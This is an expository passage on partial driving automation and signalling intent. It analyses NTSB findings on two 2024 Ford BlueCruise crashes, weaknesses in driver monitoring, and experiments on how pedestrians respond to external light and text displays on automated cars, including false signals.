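Partial automation in cars handles routine driving and leaves emergencies to a driver who may not have steered for half an hour, which is nearly the opposite of what the Airbus function does.

In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road for hazards, notice when the automation fails and take over, whether or not the car warns her. The standards body SAE International classifies this as Level 2. At Level 3, or *conditional automation*, she can stop supervising but must take over when the car prompts her.

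Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the hands-free version works at up to 80 mph on motorways that Ford has mapped and approved. A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. A second version requires hands on the wheel and works at up to 113 mph on most roads with clear lane markings.

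Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily on a motorway is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking is separate and can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but only when the sensors detect them with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

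In those conditions the driver was the only dependable safeguard. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road, but it didn't mention the 65 mph cut-off or the difficulty with stationary vehicles.

### Two crashes in eight days

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio with hands-free BlueCruise engaged. It was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V was stopped in its lane. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

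The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the five seconds before impact, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. It gave no alert in the last five seconds because even a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the timer. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

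The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at about 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The drivers of both stationary cars died.

The monitor recorded this driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. But a picture its camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The monitor consistently classed his gaze as on the windscreen.

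The car's sensors did little better, first reporting the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking requires 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the driver may never have received it. A car ahead had swerved around the Elantra and may have hidden it until late, but the recording was too short for investigators to tell.

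### How far overreliance explains the crashes

The NTSB found that both drivers were distracted because they relied too much on the automation. The evidence for this is stronger in the San Antonio crash. That driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and showed afterwards that he understood BlueCruise. Police found no signs of intoxication. Conditions were good for seeing the Honda, but he spent most of the last few seconds before the crash looking at a screen.

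Alcohol makes the Philadelphia case harder to interpret. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and she also tested positive for THC. She might have failed to react even in an ordinary car. Her apparent phone use suggests she was leaving the driving to BlueCruise, but nobody can say how much the automation added to the effect of the alcohol. In San Antonio, it was the dead Honda driver who had been drinking, which may be why his car was stopped in the lane.

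Speed mattered as well. The Philadelphia driver had a view of the Elantra from about 524 feet away, less whatever the swerving car blocked. That gave her at most five seconds to see it at 71 mph, and would have given her nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 400 feet to stop from 72 mph, but under 200 feet from 45 mph.

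The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and limit speeding. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to require better monitoring, data recording and automatic crash notification. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines for all partial automation. It also repeated an earlier call for cars that detect drunk drivers.

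Ford replied that it "remains committed to safety" and would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The company also pointed out that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is a weak defence because the criticism was of the design, in which a timer restarts after a 0.2-second glance, as Ford intended.

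### Looking at an obstacle and still hitting it

Both drivers were probably looking at a screen, but drivers also crash while looking straight at the obstacle, so better driver monitoring would not fully solve the problem.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

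These drivers were attentive in the way a camera can measure, but they didn't expect to have to act. A driver has to see the object, recognise that it is in the way, conclude that the car won't deal with it, and then brake or steer. The third step is the difficult one after the car has handled everything for half an hour. The NTSB cites the study on the danger that drivers may detect a hazard but expect the automation to respond.

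A driver who waits to see whether her car will brake can leave herself little time to brake if it doesn't. Suppose she is driving at 75 mph, sees a stopped car, and expects her own car to start braking four seconds before it would hit. Until then, she can't tell from her car's motion whether it will brake. If it doesn't, and she needs the same reaction time and braking as before, she has about a tenth of a second to spare. The pedestrian facing a driverless car at a crossing has a similar problem, but the driver could have braked earlier if she had known that her car wouldn't.

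Expectation also affects whether people see a hazard. The NTSB describes a laboratory study in which people watched clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. They were right 80% of the time, even with clips lasting less than half a second. In another study, where only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, people missed obvious hazards in 57% of trials. With glances of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, the San Antonio driver would have had difficulty spotting a stopped car on a quiet motorway, where one would be unexpected.

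The 28% isn't an estimate for public roads. People on a test track may assume that researchers will keep them safe, and some drivers may reasonably have judged that a rubbish bag was safe to hit. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that instructions and gaze monitoring are enough.

### What a car can tell its driver

The simplest thing a car can show its driver is which mode it is in. Ford's dashboard has different symbols for hands-free and hands-required driving. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice switched from hands-free to hands-required and prompted the driver to hold the wheel, and he did so within two seconds both times. But the mode only covered steering, and he needed to know whether the car would brake for the Honda.

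A display of the planned manoeuvre comes closer to that. It could put a symbol on the vehicle the car is following and show when the car is about to slow down. A driver who sees a stopped car ahead with no symbol on it would know to brake. But a missing symbol is easy to overlook, and checking the dashboard for it takes her eyes off the road while the car covers 110 feet every second. Projecting the symbol onto the windscreen would help her keep her eyes on the road, but she could still fail to notice that it was missing.

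Giving drivers a reason for the car's action helps them understand it. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically. Announcing only the action ("The car is braking") led to poor driving. Giving only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") led to better driving, and drivers preferred it. Giving both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. The messages came before the car braked, so the study doesn't show what happens when the car fails to detect an obstacle and gives no message.

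Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, studied how much an in-vehicle agent should tell the driver at once. Thirty people, with an average age of 24.6, used a driving simulator with conditional automation. A small robot on board explained upcoming events and asked the driver to take over when necessary. In one drive it gave the "what" and the "why" together, and in the other it gave only the "what" unless the driver asked for more. Everything the robot said was accurate for half the drivers, while a third of the information it gave the others was wrong.

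Drivers found the robot that waited for questions more natural to deal with and felt that it responded faster. Drivers with the accurate robot took over sooner in both drives than those with the inaccurate one. They also complied with more takeover requests, but only when the robot waited for questions.

Drivers complied with 231 of 240 requests, so all the differences in compliance between groups come from nine refusals. Everyone also had the talkative robot first, so practice could account for some of the difference between the two drives. Taylor and colleagues measured trust by compliance, but a driver supervising BlueCruise has to act when the car makes no request, and the experiment didn't test that.

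### Showing the driver how uncertain the car is

An uncertainty display is meant to prepare the driver before the automation fails. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) had 59 Swedish drivers use a simulated automated car in snow. Only one of the two groups had a display that continuously showed how well the car could still drive itself.

On average, drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to. They also trusted the car less, which the researchers interpreted as better calibrated trust. These drivers spent more time looking away from the road, but the researchers considered this a benefit because people could do other tasks without reducing safety.

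Looking away while the indicator is high is reasonable in a car that reliably detects its own problems. In snow, the sensors get worse gradually, and the display can show the decline. In a Level 2 car, the same habit could be deadly. For most of the last two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the car's records showed no vehicle ahead in its lane. Those records would not have caused an indicator based on them to fall, so a driver who had learned to look away while it was high would not have been watching the road.

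A car can warn drivers about a known limit without detecting the hazard itself. A Mach-E measures its own speed, so it could tell the driver each time it passes 65 mph that the cruise control will no longer slow down for stopped vehicles. Associated Press reported that the NTSB's vice chair, Michael Graham, complained that carmakers explain such weaknesses only in manuals that many people don't read in full. Drivers may soon stop noticing a repeated message, and someone would need to test whether it makes them brake earlier.

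### Watching the driver's eyes

Monitoring drivers doesn't require them to understand the system. Early Level 2 cars used steering force to detect whether drivers were holding the wheel, which is a crude sign of attention. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

Cameras are better, but much depends on the rules in the software. The European car-testing programme Euro NCAP sets stricter requirements for its top ratings than the 2022 Mach-E met, as the NTSB explains:

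| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Missed in the NTSB's test | Must detect it |

A Mach-E driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, spending 96% of the time looking away. Under the stricter rules, the driver could still look away almost 60% of the time by alternating just under three seconds away with two seconds on the road, but would notice much more in two seconds than in 0.2.

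The stricter rules would probably have helped in San Antonio. The NTSB says the driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30. That is slightly too high, because the look that triggered the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact. Counting only the time within the last 30 seconds gives a minimum of about 10 seconds, which is right at Euro NCAP's limit. The records also don't show whether he looked ahead for two seconds at some point, which would have restarted the count. At the least, the two alerts he received would have come about two seconds earlier.

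Even a perfect gaze monitor would have rated the Volvo drivers attentive. Monitoring can stop drivers from watching a film, but it can't detect whether they expect to have to brake themselves.

Since 2024, the European Union has required new models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and the requirement was due to cover all new cars from July 2026. The United States had no federal standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB reported in March 2026, although NHTSA had presented some research. China's industry ministry published a draft standard in September 2025 that would require driver monitoring in cars with partial automation.

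### Limiting where and how fast the system runs

A limit built into the car works even if the driver is drunk or ignores every message. Ford already restricts hands-free driving to approved motorways, which the NTSB praised because it doesn't leave the choice of road to the driver. But the restriction didn't account for roadworks. The Philadelphia work zone had narrower lanes and a lower speed limit, but the lanes were still wide enough for BlueCruise to keep running normally.

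The Mach-E also had a function that adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, as the Philadelphia driver evidently did. They could also set it to allow 20 mph above the limit, which would still have let the car go through the work zone at up to 65 mph. At 45 mph, the car would have had about 60% less energy to lose in braking or in the crash than it had at its actual speed.

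A hands-free mode that works at up to 80 mph is a poor match for a cruise control that doesn't respond to stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this mismatch comes close to abuse, because the designers left the driver with the rare and difficult part of the task and made it easier for her to stop paying attention. Capping hands-free driving at 65 mph would remove the mismatch, but the car would then be slower than much of the traffic around it, and the sensors could still miss a stopped car. The NTSB didn't propose a particular limit, but it wants guidelines that tie the maximum speed to what the whole system can do.

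European regulators face the same question with Tesla's supervised driving software. *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that a Swedish transport authority was recommending a vote against Europe-wide approval unless Tesla removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits.

Another kind of limit gives the driver more to do. Some systems let drivers steer slightly within the lane without switching off, and hold the centre of the lane less precisely. A 2024 study cited by the NTSB found that this shared steering improved driver engagement, probably because drivers can feel that the system is imperfect. Smoother systems can have the opposite effect, an example of Endsley's automation conundrum. In a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer system that steered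 for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same manufacturer.

Drivers don't always obey a rule to keep their hands on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues (2025) recorded everyday driving with systems that have this rule and found that drivers received a first warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

### Names and advertising

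Drivers form expectations about a car before they first switch the system on. At the hearing on the two crashes, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. Homendy described hands-free systems as convenience features rather than safety improvements, according to the Associated Press.

Experts tend to share her concern about marketing. Claims Journal reports that two-thirds of the more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed in ten countries believed advertising overstates what these systems can do. The brake manufacturer Brembo paid for the survey, which measured opinion rather than crashes.

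An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of owners gives more direct evidence of a mismatch. The share who were comfortable treating their partly automated car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Names and advertisements may explain some of that range, but so may how the systems drive and who buys the cars.

Some places regulate the marketing of partial automation more strictly than its design. Since 2023, California has barred manufacturers from naming or describing a partial system in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. Manufacturers must also give buyers a notice of the system's functions and limits. In December 2025, the state's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving was deceptive. The federal government has no equivalent rule on names.

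In Europe, United Nations Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers approval of driver assistance of this kind. It requires manufacturers to monitor the driver's engagement and forbids them to mislead customers about what the system can do. In April 2025, after three people died in a crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for assistance systems. Chinese regulators were still considering tighter oversight in July 2026.

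Accurate names are worth having, but one probably wouldn't have prevented either Ford crash, because "BlueCruise" is already a modest name. The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the two crashes. That finding is well supported for the San Antonio driver, but the same report says elsewhere that investigators couldn't determine how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with the system.

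### Whether to inform drivers or constrain them

The best argument for giving drivers information is that Ford's drivers never received what they most needed to know. The San Antonio driver had 12 seconds to see the Honda, and he would have had a much stronger reason to watch the road if he had known that his car would probably not brake for it. General warnings to stay alert didn't work for him, but a specific one might have. Information can also help in situations that the designers didn't foresee and so couldn't build a limit for.

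However, the Volvo drivers had heard about the limits of their system, and more than a quarter still crashed. A message also does little for someone who is drunk or looking at a phone. A speed cap would have reduced the danger in Philadelphia regardless of what the driver knew or believed.

The case for constraining the system is stronger where the car can detect the relevant condition itself. It can measure its speed, recognise a work-zone sign and check whether emergency braking is on, so there is little reason to leave those to the driver's judgement. But it can't warn her about a stopped car that its sensors have missed. Avoiding a collision then depends on her knowing beforehand that she must brake in such cases, and on a speed low enough to give her time.

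Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to drive along with it. Shared steering is one way to do the second, but it works only while the driver's hands are on the wheel, so it doesn't suit hands-free systems like the one Ford sells by subscription.

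## Showing intent to people outside the vehicle

A pedestrian at the kerb can only watch an automated car approach and decide whether to step out, whereas a driver who doubts the car can brake. Car makers can make the car's plan clearer through the way it moves. They can also add an *external interface* (researchers often write eHMI, for external human–machine interface), which uses light, text or sound to signal to people outside what the car is about to do.

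### Movement that makes the goal clear

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call motion *legible* if an observer who has seen only the path so far can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict when there is more than one possible goal, because a straight line is the most predictable path, but a path that bends away from the wrong goal may let the observer infer the correct one sooner.

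Their model assumes that the observer expects a robot to move efficiently. For each goal, she compares the cheapest route from the start with the cheapest route that includes the path she has already seen. The bigger the detour, the less likely that goal becomes. If she had no reason to favour either goal beforehand, then:

probability of a goal ∝ exp(cheapest cost from the start − cost so far − cheapest cost from here)

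Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and could be going to (−3, 4) or (3, 4), and each unit of distance has a weight of 1. Both goals are 5 units away. The robot heads straight for the right-hand goal and reaches (1.5, 2), where it is 2.5 units from that goal and 4.92 from the other. The initial distance to the goal and the distance travelled so far are the same for both goals and cancel out, so the odds in favour of the right-hand goal are exp(4.92 − 2.5), or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92%.

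If the robot exaggerates and goes through (2, 2) instead, it is 2.24 units from the right-hand goal and 5.39 from the other. The odds rise to about 23 to 1, and the probability to 96%. The whole path is only about 1% longer than the straight line. Some of the gain comes from the robot having travelled further by that point. After 2.5 units of travel, the probability is 94% on the exaggerated path and 92% on the straight one.

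Exaggerating the path makes the robot's goal clearer only up to a point. If the path swung out to (6, 2), the formula would give the intended goal a probability of more than 99%, because it includes only two goals, but a person watching would probably wonder why the robot was going that way.

Early braking applies the same idea to a car. The driverless car in the crossing example could wait nearly three seconds before braking. If it instead brakes at the same gentle rate for the first second, it slows from 30 to about 23 kilometres an hour. It can then hold that speed and brake again near the crossing. It stops less than a second later than if it had waited, but the pedestrian has evidence of its plan almost two seconds sooner. A car that was going to drive past would have no reason to slow down, just as a robot going left would have no reason to veer right.

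A car may also slow down for reasons other than yielding to a pedestrian. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, tested this in virtual reality with a car that always braked from 30 mph, either to let the pedestrian cross or to join a queue at a red light beyond her. It braked at 2.43 metres per second squared when yielding and at 1.52 when joining the queue. After one second, it would have been doing about 24.5 mph when yielding and 26.6 mph when joining the queue, a difference that is hard to see head-on.

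People still learned something from the car's movement. When the car showed no signal, they started to cross while it was between 6 and 39 metres away in 21% of the trials where it was yielding and 11% of those where it was not. Most of the other crossings started either as soon as the gap opened or once a yielding car had nearly stopped. An external interface can help most between those two points, when the car is slowing and nobody can be sure why.

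### Lights and words on the outside of a car

Designers have tried light bands, symbols, text, projected zebra crossings and a smile on the front grille. Messages that instruct the pedestrian ("Walk") are quicker to understand than messages that describe the car ("Braking"), but a car is in a poor position to give instructions because it may not have checked the rest of the road.

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports the most informative experiment on how people come to rely on such a signal. Sixty people aged 18 to 35, mostly students or university employees, each did 50 simulated crossings in a nine-metre-long room in Leeds. They walked about with a city street projected around them and a single lane to cross. A car came round a corner at 30 mph and either stopped for them or drove on. In three-quarters of the trials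 where it stopped, a thick white band of light pulsed around the car. The researchers had explained to participants what the light meant.

For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others one second after. Both groups entered the road earlier with the light than without it, and those who saw it before the braking entered earliest. Both groups also felt less at risk, understood the car better and trusted it more with the light. These benefits matter because a pedestrian who waits for a car to stop completely delays both herself and the traffic.

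Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, found similar benefits among other road users. Forty people in virtual reality headsets took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver by walking, pedalling a stationary bicycle, and using a steering wheel and pedals. The automated cars had a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed when they were yielding. In all three roles, people felt safer with the light, trusted the cars more, found the system more useful and reported less mental effort. These benefits mostly held up when bystanders were in view or another road user crossed the participant's path.

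In the driver's task, a signal could provide information that movement couldn't. Three cars arrived at a junction without signs or traffic lights, and German priority rules required each to wait for another. Because all three were supposed to stand still, the drivers couldn't tell from the other cars' movement who would go first. A light on the automated car could break the deadlock.

A single design for everyone would also spare people from learning a separate signal for each kind of road user. The cars in this experiment always yielded when their lights signalled that they would, so the higher trust was justified, but the results can't show whether cyclists and drivers would notice a false signal. A light band is no use to someone who can't see it, and in Colley's earlier work, people with visual impairments preferred clear speech.

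### When the signal is false

After 36 crossings, including 18 in which the light had correctly shown that the car would stop, Kaleefathullah and colleagues switched the light on but let the car drive past at full speed. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, a little under three seconds before it passed. In that trial, 35% of the participants were on the road when the car passed.

Nearly everyone had stopped at the edge of the road before the light came on. Some then stepped out almost at once and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing. The others waited, or started to cross and stepped back. People almost never walked out in front of a car that drove past without a light, so the light seems to have led them to step out.

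The main analysis behind that comparison left out seven people for repeatedly walking out in front of cars that weren't stopping, apparently because nothing in the simulator could hurt them. Excluding them makes the remaining 53 look more careful on ordinary trials, but it doesn't explain why about a third of those generally careful people walked out when the light came on.

On the first false signal, people used to an early light did not differ significantly from people used to a light that came on after braking began. The researchers had expected the early light to be more dangerous, because it would teach people to cross before the car showed any sign of braking. Lighting the band only after braking has begun may reduce how often a car signals falsely, but it didn't stop people from believing a false signal.

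The second false signal, 13 crossings later, had a different result. Nobody in the early-light group was on the road when the car passed, but some of the late-light group were. The researchers suggest that the early light, unlike the late one, left people enough time to learn to check whether the car was slowing. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but it's plausible, because an early signal gives people a chance to compare it with the car's movement if they have a reason to.

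*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) tested how people respond when a car shows the wrong symbol. The car normally showed a green walking figure when it would stop and a yellow hand when it wouldn't. Nine of the 18 participants saw the wrong symbol once, in the ninth of 12 trials. For some the car drove on while showing the green figure, and for others it stopped while showing the hand, but all nine waited instead of stepping out.

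This is only weak reassurance, because the two cases alternated between participants and only four or five people saw the dangerous one. If each had a 35% chance of stepping out, there would still be a 12% to 18% chance that all of them waited, so the experiment is too small to contradict the Leeds result. In the other case, people did rely on the display over the car's movement. Those who saw the yellow hand stayed on the pavement even though the car had stopped for them. This underreliance on the car only delayed them.

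Ratings of trust and safety in both experiments fell sharply on the false signal and recovered on the next trial or soon after. In Leeds, average trust on the false signals was between 1.6 and 2.4 out of 10. Holländer and colleagues describe the quick recovery as a possible basis for overtrust. It could equally be reasonable, since a signal that is wrong once in a dozen or more trials is still usually right. Their statistical test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it pooled all 12 trials, and over those trials the people who saw the error felt safer on average than those who didn't. The clearest evidence for the drop is the ratings from the ninth trial.

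Only a *failure trial* like these can show whether people are still checking the car.

### Familiar signals and explained ones

In the experiment with the red light, Lee and colleagues also compared flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to let someone go, with a slow-pulsing cyan light band, which few people would have seen before. Nobody explained either signal to the participants. The signal came on whenever the car started to brake, so in six of every 30 trials, when the car was only joining the queue, it signalled people to cross in front of it even though it wasn't going to stop for them.

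The table gives the share of trials in which people started to cross while the car was still 6 to 39 metres away, and the number of collisions when the car was joining the queue. Each signal had 174 such trials, from 29 people.

| Signal | Crossed, car yielding | Crossed, car joining the queue | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
| Light band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

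The headlights made people more likely to cross in both situations. They mainly increased willingness to cross (the signal detection bias measure c fell from 1.02 to 0.68) and did less to help people tell the two situations apart (d′ rose only from 0.42 to 0.54). The unfamiliar light band made hardly any difference.

All 14 collisions involved only five people, so a few individuals account for the whole difference in the last column. Nine of the 11 collisions with flashing headlights happened the first or second time in a block that the car failed to stop. People then grew more cautious and, as the trials went on, took longer to set off in front of a yielding car with flashing headlights, apparently because they had begun to wait for the braking to become obvious. As a result, the signal saved them less time than it could have.

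The same adjustment seems to happen on real roads. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sheppard and colleagues in which Malaysian drivers, who see many unreliable turn indicators, relied more on how other vehicles moved to judge what their drivers would do, while British drivers relied heavily on the indicators. If early automated cars give unreliable signals, people may learn to ignore the signals of later, better ones.

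Explaining a new signal appears to have much the same effect as familiarity. In the Leeds study, where people had been told what the light band meant, it led them to cross sooner, but it also led a third of them to step into the road when the signal was false. A similar band had neither effect in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where people were given no explanation. The explanation may not account for the whole difference, because the Leeds band was also made thicker and brighter after people in pilot tests sometimes overlooked it.

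An explanation could cover the signal's limits as well as its meaning. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching pedestrians that a car may light up for somebody else, such as a person at a zebra crossing further along. This is sensible, but their experiment didn't test it. Explanation may also not be enough, since the Volvo drivers who crashed into an obstacle in plain view had heard about their car's limits too. Experience seems to teach people faster, as one of the two Leeds groups stopped stepping out altogether after a single false signal.

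### Several lanes, several cars

Most experiments use one car and one lane. On a wider road, a car can signal its own intent accurately and still lead someone into the path of another car.

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 45 people in their twenties as they crossed a four-lane street in virtual reality. Cars approached in the two lanes ahead of them at 14.4 kilometres an hour, four seconds apart, and in some trials only one lane's cars yielded. Each lane's cars had no display, a description of what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop").

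When neither lane had displays, people waited 11.7 seconds on average before crossing. Displays in the near lane alone cut this to 8.9 seconds with descriptions and 7.6 with instructions, and displays in the far lane alone cut it to a little over nine seconds. One display shortened the wait because it saved people from judging a car's movement. But when cars in both lanes had displays, people had to read and reconcile the messages. They waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, longer than with no displays, and reported more mental effort.

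A "Walk" display on a yielding car in the far lane could also draw attention away from the near lane, where the cars weren't stopping. It misled 53% of people when the near-lane cars had no display. A display describing what the far-lane car was doing misled only 11%. Showing "Stop" on the near-lane cars barely helped, since 47% were still misled. When the near-lane cars instead showed what they were doing, the figure fell to 9%.

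Descriptions did not always mislead fewer people than instructions. In the opposite situation, when the near-lane car yielded and the far-lane car didn't, the result depended on which lanes had displays. With a display only in the near lane, the instruction misled 42% of people and the description 16%. With displays in both lanes, the instruction misled only 4% and the description around 30%. Ye and colleagues' participants also preferred instructions, rating them more useful and more satisfying.

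The 53% is not comparable with the 35% from Leeds, because Ye and colleagues counted a pedestrian as misled if she spent unusually little time both looking at the relevant cars and waiting, compared with trials in which there was no display to mislead her. She might still have crossed safely. A more direct measure of risk is the time between a pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car arriving there. In the near lane, this margin averaged 2.6 seconds without displays, 1.7 to 2.0 with displays in one lane and 1.2 to 1.9 with displays in both. The researchers treat anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

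Margins are shorter partly because people cross sooner, and a pedestrian who is sure of a car's plan may not need 2.6 seconds. But with displays in both lanes, people waited longer and still had shorter margins, so they lost both time and safety. Serious conflicts in the near lane were more common among people who reported more trust in automated vehicles and their displays, and less common among those who said they understood the displays well. These are only correlations, but they are one reason to think that explaining the displays' limits could help.

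Cars could avoid conflicting messages by signalling selectively. A car could light up only while it is slowing for someone and its movement is ambiguous, and stay dark once it has obviously stopped. On a road with several lanes, it could wait to invite a pedestrian to cross until the other lanes are also clear, but it would then need reliable information about cars it doesn't control. If cars often stop without lighting up, however, a pedestrian can infer very little from an unlit car and has to go by its movement anyway. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Colley and colleagues tested selective signalling.

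### One false signal in 10,000 crossings

Suppose that once in every 10,000 crossings, a car's display shows that the car will stop when it won't. If 35% of people step out on a false signal, as in Leeds, the ten false signals in 100,000 crossings would lead about 3.5 people to walk into the car's path. At one false signal in 1,000 crossings, the number would be 35 people per 100,000 crossings, and at one in a million, it would be about one person in three million crossings.

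If a display saved each pedestrian four seconds, as instructions in the near lane did for Ye and colleagues' participants, 100,000 crossings would save about 110 hours of waiting. Few people would accept several pedestrians stepping in front of moving cars to save that much time. A display with this error rate would therefore be justified only if it prevented at least one equally dangerous misjudgement in every 29,000 crossings or so. It might, since people also misread cars that have no signal. Lee and colleagues' participants had two collisions without a signal and one with the light band, but these numbers are far too small to show which is safer.

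The Leeds figure of 3.5 counts everyone who was on the road when the car went by, so it is not a collision rate. The lane was 4.19 metres wide and the car 1.90, so a car in the middle of the lane would have left a gap of about 1.1 metres on the pedestrian's side. Only people who had gone further than that would have been hit. The simulated car also kept going whatever pedestrians did, while a real one might detect the pedestrian and brake. At 30 mph, hard braking would stop it in about 13 metres, plus the distance it travelled before the brakes took hold.

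The participants also differed from most pedestrians. They were young, knew that the car couldn't hurt them, heard no engine and had nothing to attend to except one car. A pedestrian on a real street would risk injury by stepping out, but might also be looking at a phone or following the person in front. The Leeds participants had seen only 18 correct signals before the first false one. After several years of correct signals, people could be much less inclined to check.

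The cause of a wrong signal also matters. If a car lights up for a different pedestrian further along the road, its sensors may be working well and it can still brake for the one who steps out. If a sensor fault caused the false signal, the same fault could stop the car from detecting the pedestrian who steps out. A maker that relies on emergency braking to protect pedestrians when the display is wrong needs to show that the two don't fail together.

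Ordinary brake lights have a long record of crash data, but displays for pedestrians have nothing comparable yet. Until they do, the calculation is mainly useful for setting a target for a display's maximum error rate.

### What the rules on vehicle lights allow

A maker can't choose a signal on effectiveness alone. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, and people should not take a flash as an invitation to go. Lee and colleagues point out that flashing the headlights, the signal that had the strongest effect on their participants, is therefore not an accepted way to give way in Britain. Drivers habitually use it that way anyway, but an automated car that did the same would be going against the signal's official meaning.

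The US federal lighting standard forbids manufacturers from adding a lamp that makes the required ones less effective. A bright band of light pulsing near the turn signals could make them less effective. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lights on its cars to show when its Level 3 system was driving, though California's approval was for test vehicles.

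These turquoise lights show that a car is driving itself, but not what it will do next. A pedestrian who sees one knows not to look for eye contact but still has to work out whether the car will stop. She may also assume the light means more than it does. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Faas and colleagues in which some pedestrians worried that displaying the self-driving mode would make people trust the vehicle too much and pay less attention. The economist Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that automated cars will always be cautious and that pedestrians may take advantage of this by crossing carelessly. A light that identifies automated cars would make this easier.

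### Ships that share their planned routes

Ships can give much fuller notice of their intent than cars can. They already broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, and they are far enough apart for crews to have time to read a plan. A European project, Sea Traffic Management, added a function that broadcasts the next seven waypoints of a ship's planned route. Other ships can show this route on their electronic charts, along with a prediction of where and when the two ships will meet.

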